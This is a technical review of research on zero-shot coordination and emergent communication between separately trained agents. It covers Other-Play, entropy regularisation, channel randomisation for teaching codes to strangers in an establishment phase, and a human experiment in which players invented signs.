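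Agents can also avoid this problem by using an action whose meaning doesn't depend on agreement. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog with equal probability and Bob has to say which it is. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess and earn 1 point.

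| What Alice does | Score with her own partner | Average score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Light on for cat, off for dog | 10 | 0 |
| Light on for dog, off for cat | 10 | 0 |
| Pay to show the animal | 7 | 7 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 |

The zeros are averages of 10 and −10, assuming the stranger is equally likely to use either light code. Under the Other-Play objective, Alice's best choice is to pay. Hanabi hints work the same way, because the rules guarantee that a card hinted as blue is blue. Cross-play in Hanabi can therefore improve a great deal even if the agents still can't agree with new partners on what arbitrary symbols mean.

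### Other ways of respecting symmetry

Other-Play requires the game's symmetries as input, and its agents learn to respect them only approximately. Later methods address one or both of these weaknesses.

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built the symmetry into the neural network. In Hanabi, their network computes its output for several shuffles of the colours, translates each output back into the real colours, and averages the results. A change of colours in the input then always produces the matching change in the output. With ten of the 120 possible shuffles, the cross-play score rose from 15.32 (±0.65) to 16.08 (±0.42), which is within the margin of error. The share of cross-play games lost outright fell more clearly, from 30.8% to 19.7%.

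Separately trained agents can also disagree in ways that aren't strict symmetries of the game. For example, two strategies may earn the same total reward through different courses of play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a wider class of relabellings, those that turn the best-scoring strategies into other best-scoring strategies. No one has to supply these in advance, because each builder trains a few ordinary pairs, searches for relabellings under which they still score well, and then runs Other-Play with them. In Hanabi, Other-Play scored 21.64 in cross-play with eleven learned relabellings, compared with 8.61 with all 120 colour shuffles.

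The same method did much worse in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank from about 156 points to 12, but mostly because the self-play score fell from 162.3 to 27.8. The cross-play score rose only from 6.7 to 15.8.

The simplest method uses no symmetries. Training programs commonly give agents a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices, so that they keep trying different things. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made this bonus much larger than usual. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

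The urn game suggests why this might work. In that game, a small accidental lead for one signal grows into a code because success reinforces it. A strong enough entropy bonus pulls the choices back towards equality before this can happen. Forkel and colleagues proved that in any cooperative game of this type, training with a bonus above a certain level leads to the same strategy from every starting point, and that this strategy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers an idealised form of training, with a separate parameter for every choice in every situation and exact, infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy steps of ordinary size, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture.

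In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 was enough to lift cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45, almost level with self-play.

| Study | Training in two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2020 | Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Muglich and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| | Other-Play, colour shuffles | 23.81 | 8.61 |
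| | Other-Play, learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues, 2025 | Self-play, entropy bonus 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| | Self-play, entropy bonus 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

Comparing methods is safest within a single study. Ordinary self-play gave cross-play scores from 2.52 to 15.45 depending on the program and its settings, so part of the difference between methods in different studies may have nothing to do with symmetry. Averages can also mislead. The average of 4.02 in the table comes with a median of 0.12, so most pairings scored almost nothing and a few did well.

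A large entropy bonus can also keep agents from learning a good strategy. Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for showing the animal in the cat-and-dog game from 3 to 8. Showing it is still the best choice for strangers, with a payoff of 2 against 1 for ending the game. But a bonus large enough to prevent a private light code also makes Bob's answers so random during training that Alice learns not to show the animal. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between playing with training partners and playing with new ones closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well. The resulting strategy also treats all symmetric options alike, so, like Other-Play, it cannot turn free, interchangeable symbols into a code.

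### Are random seeds a fair stand-in for independent builders?

Most of these cross-play scores come from one program trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Treutlein and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which builders may agree on the general idea of a training method but may not share seeds, parameters or code.

Wolski and colleagues approximated this standard in August 2026 with Other-Play in Yokai. They made 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as the type of network, the number of layers, the starting weights and how the learning rate changed over time. They trained each version from eight seeds, then discarded the 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 in self-play. Among the remaining 11, average cross-play scores were nearly equal within a version (4.89, 95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and across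 versions (4.85, 95% confidence interval 4.75 to 4.94).

This is good evidence that small coding choices don't matter much in this game once a program works. It is weaker evidence about agents built independently, because one team made all the versions and already agreed on what Other-Play was supposed to do. Separate teams might read the description differently or supply different lists of symmetries. Discarding half the versions also removed the partners that performed badly, which a real agent might still have to work with.

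Results from Hanabi are less reassuring. In the original Other-Play experiment, agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated and different strategies emerged. Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with different entropy bonuses were compatible only if the bonuses were high enough and close to each other. Developers who use the same method but choose different bonuses could therefore produce agents that fail to cooperate.

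### Partners who succeed but read the same signal differently

Incompatible codes usually show up as soon as agents change partners, but two partners can use the same signals in opposite ways without ever making a mistake. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) produced such cases in *Successful Misunderstandings*, using a signalling game played from separate rooms. The sender sees whether the state is red or green, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Each state has one right action, but the agents don't know which. Neither sees what happens in the other's room, so they share only the signal and the reward. Each agent learns both roles.

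Suppose the right actions are to open the switch for red and close it for green. Ann says "zip" for red, and Bob has learned to open the switch when he hears it. When Bob is the sender, he says "zip" for green, and Ann has learned to close the switch. Every exchange succeeds, but "zip" means red when Ann says it and green when Bob does, so in effect they have two one-way codes. Nothing makes Ann use a word the same way when she sends and when she receives, because her rewards as a sender depend only on how Bob listens, and her rewards as a receiver depend only on how he speaks.

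With two signals, there are two possible codes in each direction, so the codes for the two directions should match about half the time. In 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, pairs reached the maximum reward of 1.00 after 10,000 episodes, but the receiver did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal in only 49% of games. In about 40% of the repetitions, the receiver's action matched what the sender would have done in every game, and in another 40% it never matched.

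The misunderstanding mattered when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 episodes, the average reward was 0.80. A success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, so about 90% of games succeeded. The groups that had trouble were those whose first two members had used the signals in opposite ways. A newcomer, Cem, can't learn to speak like both Ann and Bob, and each of them now has to understand two speakers.

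Three agents that all play with one another from the start avoid the problem. Bob interprets each signal in only one way, so Ann and Cem must use the same signals for him to understand both. Bob and Cem must likewise use the same signals for Ann. All three therefore speak alike, and since they understand each other, they also listen alike. In the experiment, the receiver did what the sender would have done in 98% of games, and a fourth agent could join with almost no loss (0.99).

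A larger group doesn't ensure a shared code if some members never play each other. When two of three agents never played each other, the group still reached a reward of 0.99, but only half of the receiver's actions matched what the sender would have done. Once the two could play together, the average reward settled at 0.71. Four agents in two separate groups had the same problem.

These agents may have found it unusually hard to recover because they kept separate records for sending and receiving, and because they had stopped experimenting deliberately by episode 5,000, long before any new partner arrived. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents trained themselves to say what they had heard, which gave them a link between listening and speaking that Ann and Bob lack. For pairs without such a link, Kondylidis and colleagues suggest training with a third agent and removing it once all three understand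 each other.

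## Teaching a code to a stranger at the start of an episode

Training with a third partner can give a small group a common code, but a stranger still won't know it. A more general solution is for partners to set up a code during their encounter. In *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (2024), Cope and Schoots tested whether neural agents can learn to do this. The term "establishment phase" comes from this experiment.

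### One episode

The game has three possible observations, the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and five symbols, here called A to E. One agent is the teacher and the other is the student. An episode might go like this:

| Step | Teacher sees | Student sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Teacher sends D |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Teacher sends A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Teacher sends E |
| 4 | 3 | nothing | Teacher sends A |
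| 5 | nothing | nothing | Student receives A and answers "3" |

Steps 1 to 3 are the establishment phase, or lesson, in which both agents see each observation once, in random order. Steps 4 and 5 are the use phase, in which the student sees the symbol but not the observation. Performance is the share of episodes in which the student's final answer is right, so random guessing scores 1/3. The teacher can choose any of the 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 codes that give each observation its own symbol.

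Each agent is an LSTM, a neural network with gates that control what its short-term memory keeps. The same network can play either role. During training, the Gumbel-Softmax technique lets gradients pass through the channel. In tests, the teacher sends the symbol with the highest score.

### Why ordinary training skips the lesson

If only the final answer counts, a pair can get a perfect score without using the lesson. Once A always means 3, the student can answer correctly from step 4 alone. Using the lesson wouldn't raise the score, so training doesn't reinforce it.

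Cope and Schoots's six ordinary agents, which averaged 0.39 with strangers, had fixed codes of this kind. Yet as teachers they sent a different symbol with each observation during the lesson. If they used the same symbols again in step 4, as a fixed code implies, a stranger could have learned the code by attending to the lesson, but the students had learned to ignore it.

Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar competition between memorising an answer and looking it up in *On the Importance of Gating*. Their simplified network reads a list of items with yes-or-no labels, then sees one item again and has to give its label from the list. Each item has a usual label, but has the opposite label with probability ε each time it appears on a list. A network that memorises the usual labels is right with probability 1 − ε, while one that looks up the label on the list is always right.

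At the start of training, the speed at which the network learns to look labels up, divided by the speed at which it memorises them, is

*Pα*² / [(1 − 2ε)(1 + *α*)²].

*P* is the number of items, and *α* measures how much of an item's trace is left in short-term memory when the question comes, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). With three items and *α* = 1/2, the ratio is 0.42 if labels flip 10% of the time (ε = 0.1) and 1.67 if they flip 40% of the time (ε = 0.4). As ε approaches 1/2, the ratio grows without limit, because there is no longer a usual label to memorise.

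Tong and colleagues also found that a network that starts by memorising eventually learns to look labels up, though this can take an extremely long time if its memory fades quickly. It switches because memorising still leaves some errors to correct. In Cope and Schoots's ordinary training, a fixed code leaves no errors, so training doesn't push the agents to use the lesson. Cope and Schoots tried two remedies, both of which interfere with the channel during training.

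### Message mutation

Message mutation changes some of the teacher's symbols during the lesson. Each training episode goes as follows:

1. The teacher picks a symbol for the observation that both agents see.
2. With a set probability, the channel replaces it with a random symbol that has not yet gone out in this episode.
3. The student receives the result. The teacher sees it too, as a record of its own last message.
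4. After three such steps, the teacher sees the hidden observation and sends a symbol, which the channel leaves alone.
5. The student answers, and the training procedure judges both agents by the code that the student actually received.

Suppose a teacher normally sends A for 1, B for 2 and C for 3, and the channel turns C into E. If the hidden observation is 3, the teacher now has to send E, because the student has never received C. If the channel instead turns C into A before the agents have seen 1, the teacher has to choose a new symbol for 1 during the lesson.

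Judging only the final answer wouldn't work here. The mutations affect only the lesson, so a pair with a fixed code could ignore them and still answer correctly. Cope and Schoots therefore trained the agents to minimise the sum of three penalties:

*L* = *L*(student) + *L*(teacher) + *L*(diversity).

The **student's penalty** depends on how its answer compares with what the lesson implies. If the lesson paired the final symbol with one observation, the student should name that observation. If it paired the symbol with two, the student should give each a probability of 1/2. If the symbol is new, the student should give each of the three observations a probability of 1/3. The penalty doesn't depend on the true answer, so a student that follows the lesson isn't penalised for a teacher's mistake.

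The **teacher's penalty** compares the symbol the teacher sends in step 4 with the one the student received alongside the same observation in the lesson. Both this and the student's penalty are cross-entropies. When there is one right choice, the cross-entropy is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to that choice. It is zero when *p* is 1 and becomes very large as *p* approaches 0.

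The **diversity penalty** is the number of times the most common symbol appeared in the lesson. It ranges from 1, when each observation has its own symbol, to 3, when all the observations share one symbol.

Mutation therefore trains both agents to keep track of the code as the lesson goes along. But the researchers have to specify in the training procedure where the lesson is and what counts as following it.

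### Channel permutation

Channel permutation relabels all the symbols consistently for one episode:

1. Before the episode, the channel draws one of the 120 possible shuffles of the five symbols at random.
2. It passes every symbol through this shuffle, in the lesson and in the use phase.
3. The training procedure scores only the student's final answer, and the next episode gets a new shuffle.

Suppose the shuffle turns A into D, B into A and C into E, and the teacher habitually sends A, B and C for observations 1, 2 and 3. The teacher goes through the observations in the order 2, 3, 1, so the student receives A with 2, E with 3 and D with 1. If the hidden observation is 3, the teacher sends C as usual and the student receives E, which it can match to 3 from the earlier pairs. The shuffle can change in the next episode, so C may then arrive as B.

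The teacher can keep the same habit in every episode, because the channel treats each symbol the same way in both phases. The student, however, receives a code drawn at random from 60 possible codes, and can learn which one it is only from the lesson.

The idea has precedents in work on learning from a few examples. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) describes shuffling the labels of image classes between episodes so that the network can't slowly store the pairings in its weights.

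### Why relabelling works here

Random relabelling makes messages useless in a one-shot game, and the final symbol here is just as uninformative when taken by itself. If *X* is the hidden observation, *M* the final symbol and *K* everything the student received in the lesson, then for a teacher with a consistent one-to-one code

I(*X*; *M*) = 0, but I(*X*; *M* | *K*) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

I denotes mutual information, and identifying one of three equally likely observations takes 1.58 bits. A student that answers from the final symbol alone is right 1/3 of the time, whatever rule it uses. To do better, a student must compare the symbol with its memory of the lesson. A student that has learned to do this can read any of the 60 codes, including one that a stranger teaches it.

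Permutation doesn't strictly rule out a fixed code, because the agents could use the lesson to work out the shuffle, as Cope and Schoots pointed out in their 2021 preprint. In their example, the teacher sends every symbol in a prearranged order, whatever the two agents are looking at. The student notes how each symbol arrives, reverses the shuffle, and then reads the final message with a fixed code. With five symbols this takes five steps, but the lesson's three steps would be enough if the fixed code used only three of the symbols. Such a pair would communicate perfectly in self-play but fail with strangers that had a different order or code.

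Cope and Schoots also consider agents that memorise every possible code and use the lesson only to identify which one is being used. With *N* symbols and *k* observations there are *N*!/(*N* − *k*)! codes. For 20 symbols and 10 observations that is about 670 billion, which they calculate would take at least 10 billion bits to store. They argue that a network trained on so many codes has to learn the general skill instead.

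That argument can't explain the paper's own results. By the same method, 60 codes take about 420 bits, while the layer sizes given in the paper add up to roughly 50,000 parameters of 32 bits each. Training with full permutation took some 240,000 episodes, enough for the student to meet every code thousands of times. With so few codes, a student that had memorised all 60 and could recognise the right one from the lesson would do just as well with a stranger.

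Limited capacity may not be the main factor in larger systems either. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. As its training tasks became more varied, the network switched sharply from memorising to learning from context. Nguyen and Reddy attribute the switch to the relative speeds at which separate parts of the network learned the two solutions, not to a lack of room for memorising.

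### How well the agents did with strangers

Cope and Schoots turned off all randomisation for the tests and paired agents from separate training runs. Each pairing played 170 games with one agent as the teacher and 170 with the roles reversed. The columns on the right show how well agents in each role responded to an unfamiliar code and whether the teacher gave each observation its own symbol.

| Training | Success with strangers | Student responsiveness | Teacher responsiveness | Diversity |
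|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutation, probability 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Mutation, probability 1.0 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Permutation, all five symbols | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both remedies nearly eliminated the problem. The difference between 0.98 and 0.96 means little, especially as Cope and Schoots picked the best of eleven mutation probabilities and trained only three agents at each, compared with six agents for full permutation.

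The three-part penalty wasn't enough without the mutations. Agents trained with the penalty but no mutations settled on fixed codes and did worse with strangers than agents trained at any other mutation probability. A fixed code satisfies all three penalties if the teacher also uses it during the lesson.

With mutation at every step, the agents became perfectly responsive but the teachers never learned to teach. The channel replaced each symbol with one not yet sent, so the student received three different symbols whatever the teacher sent. Without these replacements, the teachers repeated symbols. Using one symbol for two of the three observations gives a diversity of 0.5 and limits a perfect student's success to 2/3, while using one symbol for all three lowers these to 0.33 and 1/3. The agents scored between these two cases, with 0.38 for diversity and 0.49 for success.

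The right mutation probability may therefore be different in another game. Permutation involves no such balance, and success rose as the shuffle covered more of the five symbols. Shuffling only two helped a little, with very uneven results. Shuffling more made training longer, at about 130 rounds of 50 training steps for four symbols and 150 for five. Training also became reliable only when the researchers started the Gumbel-Softmax temperature at 10 and gradually lowered it to 0.1. Message mutation trained faster, but its three penalties give the agents much more guidance, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

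### Testing the teacher and the student separately

High scores between partners that trained together can't show whether the student uses the lesson. A teacher with a fixed code may well present that code in the lesson, and a student that already has the same code will then give answers that match the lesson even if it ignores it. Cope and Schoots therefore replaced the teacher with a simple program that picks a random one-to-one code for each episode and uses it consistently.

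To test a student, they let the program teach and then measured the student's average penalty. Student responsiveness is

*R* = exp(−average penalty).

To test a teacher, they let the program give the lesson and had the agent take over in step 4, after the terms had been agreed. They calculated teacher responsiveness with the same formula, using the teacher's penalty.

This makes *R* the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to the right choice. A student that gives each of the three answers a probability of 1/3 scores 0.33. The baseline students, which interpreted the program's symbols using their own fixed code, scored 0, so they must have been confidently wrong in many games.

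The student's score of 1.00 under permutation is the best evidence in the study that an agent learned a general skill. The program was not trained, so the student can't have relied on habits it shared with other agents trained by the same method. It also can't have succeeded by working out the shuffle, because the program's lessons don't follow a prearranged order.

The teacher scored 0.00 under permutation because it sent the symbol it always used, whatever code the program had taught. That symbol would still have been correct by luck about one time in five, but the score is a geometric mean, which confident mistakes pull down to almost nothing. This habit did no harm in the main experiment, where every teacher had given the lesson itself.

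It could matter if the agents changed roles during an episode. A student that had learned that E means 3 might then have to send a message about 3, and the natural choice would be E. Permutation doesn't train agents to reuse a partner's code in this way, and its channel uses a separate shuffle for each direction, so an E sent back would usually arrive as a different symbol. Each agent would have to teach its own code, and the pair would end up with two one-way codes, like Ann and Bob's. Mutation comes closer to training agents to use a partner's code, since its teachers adapted to the program's code with a score of 0.85.

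A speaker can adapt to a listener's abilities as well as its symbols. *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (2021) describes a speaker that plays several games with a listener and learns what the listener understands. If the listener goes to the microwave instead of the refrigerator, the speaker should switch to more detailed instructions. The speaker learns to adapt this way by training with a population of listeners. Channel randomisation needs just two networks, but it varies the symbols and not the listener's abilities.

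### Codes about time

Some of the agents trained with the three penalties but no mutations developed a code about time. The teacher sent the same symbols in the same order in every lesson, whatever the observations were. Suppose the order was D, A, E:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Symbol for a hidden 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 2, with D | 3, with A | 1, with E | A |
| Episode 2 | 1, with D | 2, with A | 3, with E | E |

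Here D means "what we saw first", not any particular number. The student has to remember the order of the observations, so it makes some use of the lesson, but it can ignore the symbols that come with them. When the program taught random codes, such a student scored only 0.05.

A code about time is no easier for strangers than one about numbers, because there are again 60 ways to assign a different symbol to each of three positions, and another pair may use B for "what we saw first". Both kinds of agent performed near the baseline with strangers. When Cope and Schoots added mutation or permutation, all the agents switched to codes about the observations.

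Which kind of fixed code emerged depended on whether the network's first layer, before the memory, had a non-linear function. Agents with the function talked about time, and those without it talked about numbers. In the preprint, Cope and Schoots argue that a teacher needs the function to tell the observations apart before storing them, which it must do to recall when each one appeared.

In *It's About Time* (2023; final version June 2026), Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues also found that whether agents refer to time depends on how their network is built. In their task, the sender's target was sometimes one that had appeared a few games earlier. Adding a penalty to encourage references to earlier games was not enough to produce them. When the network processed the games in sequence instead of in parallel, more than 95% of agents developed them.

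### When a lesson pays

Lessons cost the agents nothing in Cope and Schoots's game, but outside it they take time that the partners could have spent on something else. As an illustration, suppose that each of the three lesson rounds costs one point and that each correct answer afterwards earns one. Without a lesson, the student guesses and earns 1/3 per use. With a perfect lesson it earns 1, a gain of 2/3. After *n* uses, the lesson has brought in

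(2/3)*n* − 3 points.

That is −1/3 after four uses and +1/3 after five, so the partners first have a net gain at the fifth use. They would also need five uses at the 0.96 that Cope and Schoots measured for permutation, and twenty with the poor teachers that score 0.49.

The result depends on what the partners would otherwise have done with the three rounds. If they would only have guessed, they give up 3 × 1/3 = 1 point for the lesson and recover it with the second use. If there are *k* equally common meanings and each lesson round loses one point, the number of uses must exceed *k*²/(*k* − 1), which is slightly more than *k* + 1. Ten meanings require 12 uses and fifty require 52. In this case, a full lesson is worthwhile only if the partners expect to use each meaning more than once on average.

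The partners could save a round by leaving out the last meaning. A student that has learned symbols for 1 and 2 can conclude that an unfamiliar symbol means 3. The partners would then break even with the third use and come out ahead with the fourth. But a student trained by message mutation wouldn't draw this conclusion, because its penalty trains it to assign each of the three observations a probability of 1/3 when a symbol is new.

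### Larger versions of the game

The game is very small, with three observations and five symbols, and the 2024 version of the study was no larger than the preprint. The lesson covers every observation, and both agents see the same thing at the same moment, so the student never has to work out what a symbol refers to. The agents don't decide who teaches or when the lesson ends. The strangers had the same network design and training method, and differed only in their training runs. The test with the random program partly addresses this similarity for students, but nobody tested the trained teachers on a different kind of student.

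Hill, Tieleman and colleagues at DeepMind had already tested the student's half in a richer setting in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020). They put an agent in a simulated room with three household objects. When the agent looked at an object, the program supplied a sentence naming it, such as "This is a dax". After the agent had received all three names, the program rearranged the objects and the agent had to pick up the dax. The program randomly reassigned the nonsense names in every episode, which has the same effect on the student as permutation.

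With random names alone, an agent with an ordinary LSTM memory was still at chance (0.33) after a billion training steps, and so were agents with three more elaborate memories. Two of the four designs reached 0.98 once the agents also had to reconstruct what they saw and heard from their internal state, which gave the network a stronger training signal for representing it well. The LSTM agents improved only to 0.61, and results varied widely between runs. Cope and Schoots's LSTM agents had to remember three numbers for a few steps, which is much easier than remembering what three objects looked like while moving around a room.

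The agents in the room also needed an incentive to attend the lesson. They earned 0.1 points for each object they visited during the lesson and 1 point for picking up the right one afterwards. Without the smaller reward, the task was too hard to learn unless the agents got a bonus for seeking out new experiences. If an agent has to choose between a lesson and other activities, random names alone may therefore not be enough for it to learn that lessons are worthwhile.

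Agents that had trained with 20 different objects learned names for new ones almost perfectly. Accuracy fell when lessons had more objects than in training. Agents trained with three objects at a time got about 70% right with five and 50% with eight. Both scores are well above chance (20% and 12.5%), but the drop suggests that the agents had partly learned a skill specific to three-object lessons. Training with more objects at a time reduced the problem.

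The speed at which a network's memory fades may involve a trade-off. In artificial look-up tasks, Tong and colleagues found that networks with slower-fading memory learn to use the context sooner, while those with faster-fading memory do better on lists longer than any in training. In a more practical test, they fine-tuned language models with 1.5 billion parameters to choose among software tools described in the prompt. The models with slower-fading memory were moderately more accurate and less likely to call a tool that wasn't on the list, but the speed of fading made no visible difference to how the models handled longer lists.

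Several studies have applied the same principle to the vocabulary of large language models:

- **New labels.** Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, fine-tuned models of up to 540 billion parameters on examples in which arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar" replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative". The models became better at learning new tasks from examples, and at following labels that the researchers had swapped.
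- **A new vocabulary for every text.** Huang (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, gave every word or word fragment a new random representation in each text, which is close to full permutation at the scale of a whole language. The resulting model could decipher English in which a substitution cipher had replaced the characters or words, using only the patterns in the text.
- **No special training.** Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, replaced some of the words in a set of examples with unrelated words. Four models from 2024 did better when each word always had the same replacement than when the replacement changed every time, in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task. Most gains were below six percentage points. For one model that judged product reviews, the gain grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty.

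In all of these studies, people or programs supply the code and the model only learns it, so none of them tests whether two agents can teach each other. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), separately trained groups understood each other, but they used sketches that resemble their subjects, and neither group taught the other.

The benchmark in *Meta-Referential Games to Learn Compositional Learning Behaviours* (Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker, 2022) is the closest thing to a larger version of the whole game. A speaker and a listener play a series of referential games in each episode. The benchmark permutes the speaker's vocabulary and changes how the objects' features divide into meanings, so the agents have to work out the possible meanings as well as the words for them. The listener gets no separate lesson, but it sees the speaker's object after each answer and can use it to interpret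 later messages. Denamganaï and colleagues call the benchmark a "compelling challenge" for the agents they tried.

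## What strangers must already share for an establishment phase to work

Strangers need some agreement before they can start an establishment phase. Cope and Schoots supplied most of it in their teaching game by fixing the roles, the lesson and what both agents saw. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, calls what partners share in advance "common ground" and says that meaningful communication always needs some.

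Economists have studied a case in which two identical players have very little common ground. The players share no names for their options and can rely only on their own history.

### Using history to break a tie

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed repeated coordination games between two players with the same preferences. Such a game has several good solutions, and neither player knows which one the other will aim for. In some of their examples, an earlier round makes one option stand out, and the players use this precedent as a focal point.

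Suppose two players each pull one of three identical levers, trying to match, and then see what the other pulled. They match in round 1 with probability 1/3, and can match again in round 2 by pulling the same lever. If they miss, they can match in round 2 by both pulling the one lever that neither has tried.

With two levers, the players can't be sure of matching in round 2. After a miss, they have chosen different levers, and identical players have no way to decide whose choice to follow. If both stay or both switch, they miss again. They do best by choosing at random, so their chance of a match in round 2 is only 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

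Strangers can gain overall by risking early points to establish a precedent. Suppose they play the ten-lever game, with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, for many rounds. They could pull the 0.9 lever every time. Or they could each pull one of the nine better levers at random and, if they miss, keep choosing at random between the two they have just pulled until they match. They would then miss 16/9 rounds on average and earn 1 in each remaining round. Over *n* rounds, they would average about *n* − 1.8 points instead of 0.9*n*, which is more if they play at least 18 rounds. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, players sometimes even choose a dominated strategy in early rounds, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the partner does, in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

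All these plans depend on both players drawing the same conclusion from what has happened. Goyal and Janssen examined Haller and Crawford's paper with a related question: how far can learning by perfectly rational agents ensure coordination? A later game shows how coordination can fail.

### Repeat or switch?

In the two-stage lever game of Treutlein and colleagues, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. A round scores 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before making their second.

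The players have to choose at random in round 1, so their average score is 0. After a miss they choose at random again, which also averages 0. After a match, two rules guarantee another match. Both players can repeat their choice, or both can switch, which works equally well because there is only one other lever.

| Round 1 | Probability | Total for two repeaters or two switchers | Average total for a repeater with a switcher |
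|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1/2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Miss | 1/2 | −1 + 0 = −1 (average) | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Overall average | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Two players who ignore the past and guess twice average 0, and a repeater paired with a switcher does worse. If half of all agents repeat and half switch, strangers also average 0, so on average they gain nothing from their history.

Other-Play doesn't determine whether agents should repeat or switch, because it applies one relabelling to the whole episode. Renaming the levers doesn't change which rule an agent follows, so both rules earn the maximum of 0.5. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, separate training runs produced incompatible agents. A very large entropy bonus wouldn't help either. The two rules earn the same, so if training always led to a single strategy, that strategy would have to give each rule a probability of 1/2.

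With a third lever, repeating and switching would no longer tie. Repeating after a match would be better, because a player who switched would have two levers to choose from.

Treutlein and colleagues used the game to study a problem they call label-free coordination. Several builders receive the same game, but each copy has its own random labels for actions and observations. The builders agree on a training algorithm, use it separately, and contribute one agent each. The goal is to find the algorithm whose agents score highest on average when they play together.

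The researchers proved that Other-Play solves this problem if the builders also share a tie-breaking function, a rule for ranking strategies that score equally well. The function could favour strategies whose actions are more strongly correlated, which would select repeating. The experiments used an arbitrary function, a neural network with fixed random parameters that turned the record of each game into a number after a step that removed the labels. Each builder trained up to 32 strategies and kept the one with the highest average number. Agents from different builders then scored close to the optimum.

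Treutlein and colleagues took this success as a sign that the problem was badly posed, because sharing a random network means agreeing in advance on an arbitrary choice, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid. They also describe a game in which the two players have different jobs in the last round. Every optimal strategy for this game requires one particular player to switch levers after a miss. The choice of player seems arbitrary, and the researchers would prefer both players to choose at random, but an algorithm that taught this would score lower and so could not be optimal.

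They suggest that builders might instead rely on biases they all share, such as a preference for simple rules, which would favour repeating. But they concede that their stricter standard for independent builders does not clearly separate general ideas from implementation details.

The teaching game has a similar ambiguity, and its results give this suggestion some support. A student would normally assume that a symbol paired with 3 in the lesson still means 3 afterwards. But a pair could instead adopt the rule that each symbol now means the next number up, with 1 following 3. There are six possible rules, one for each way of rearranging three numbers, and a pair trained under channel permutation could get a perfect score with any of them. Yet the agents trained this way nearly always understood strangers, and the students could follow a program that kept each symbol's meaning from the lesson.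 The scoring didn't require this, so something in the networks or the training must have favoured it. Agents with a different design might not have the same bias.

### People who had to invent a code

People bring much more common ground to a first meeting, including the knowledge that a partner is probably trying to communicate. In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, Galantucci (2005) tested what people can do without a common language. Two players in separate places each controlled a figure in a virtual house with four rooms and saw only the room their own figure was in. To win a round, they had to end up in the same room, with at most one move each. Without communication, the best they could do was win half the time.

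The players could send each other marks by moving a stylus on a pad. The trace followed the stylus's sideways movement but not its vertical movement. It drifted down at a constant speed and soon faded, so letters, numerals and most drawings were unrecognisable. Each pair started with 50 points and needed 100. They gained two points for each win and lost four for each loss and one for every minute.

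Nine of ten pairs reached 100 within three hours, in 76 minutes on average. One of the nine needed repeated help from the experimenter because a player was convinced the game was pure luck. In a test afterwards, the other eight averaged −16.5 points in five minutes of play without the pad and 22.5 in five minutes with it.

Four of these eight pairs invented an establishment phase. They stopped playing for points and went through the house together, agreeing on a sign for each room. Galantucci calls this a naming tour. The game allowed the tour because a new round began only when both figures stepped into a corner of a room. After a win, both figures were in the same room and both players knew it, so a sign made then probably referred to something there. A player could make the reference clearer by bumping their figure against the icon on the floor.

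The other four pairs learned by using the signs. A player might see an unfamiliar mark, move at random, and happen to find the partner in the next room. The player could then try the same mark and see where the partner went. Pairs that made naming tours solved the game in 32 minutes on average, while these four took 99. The pairs chose their own approach, so the gap may exist because quicker players were more likely to think of a tour.

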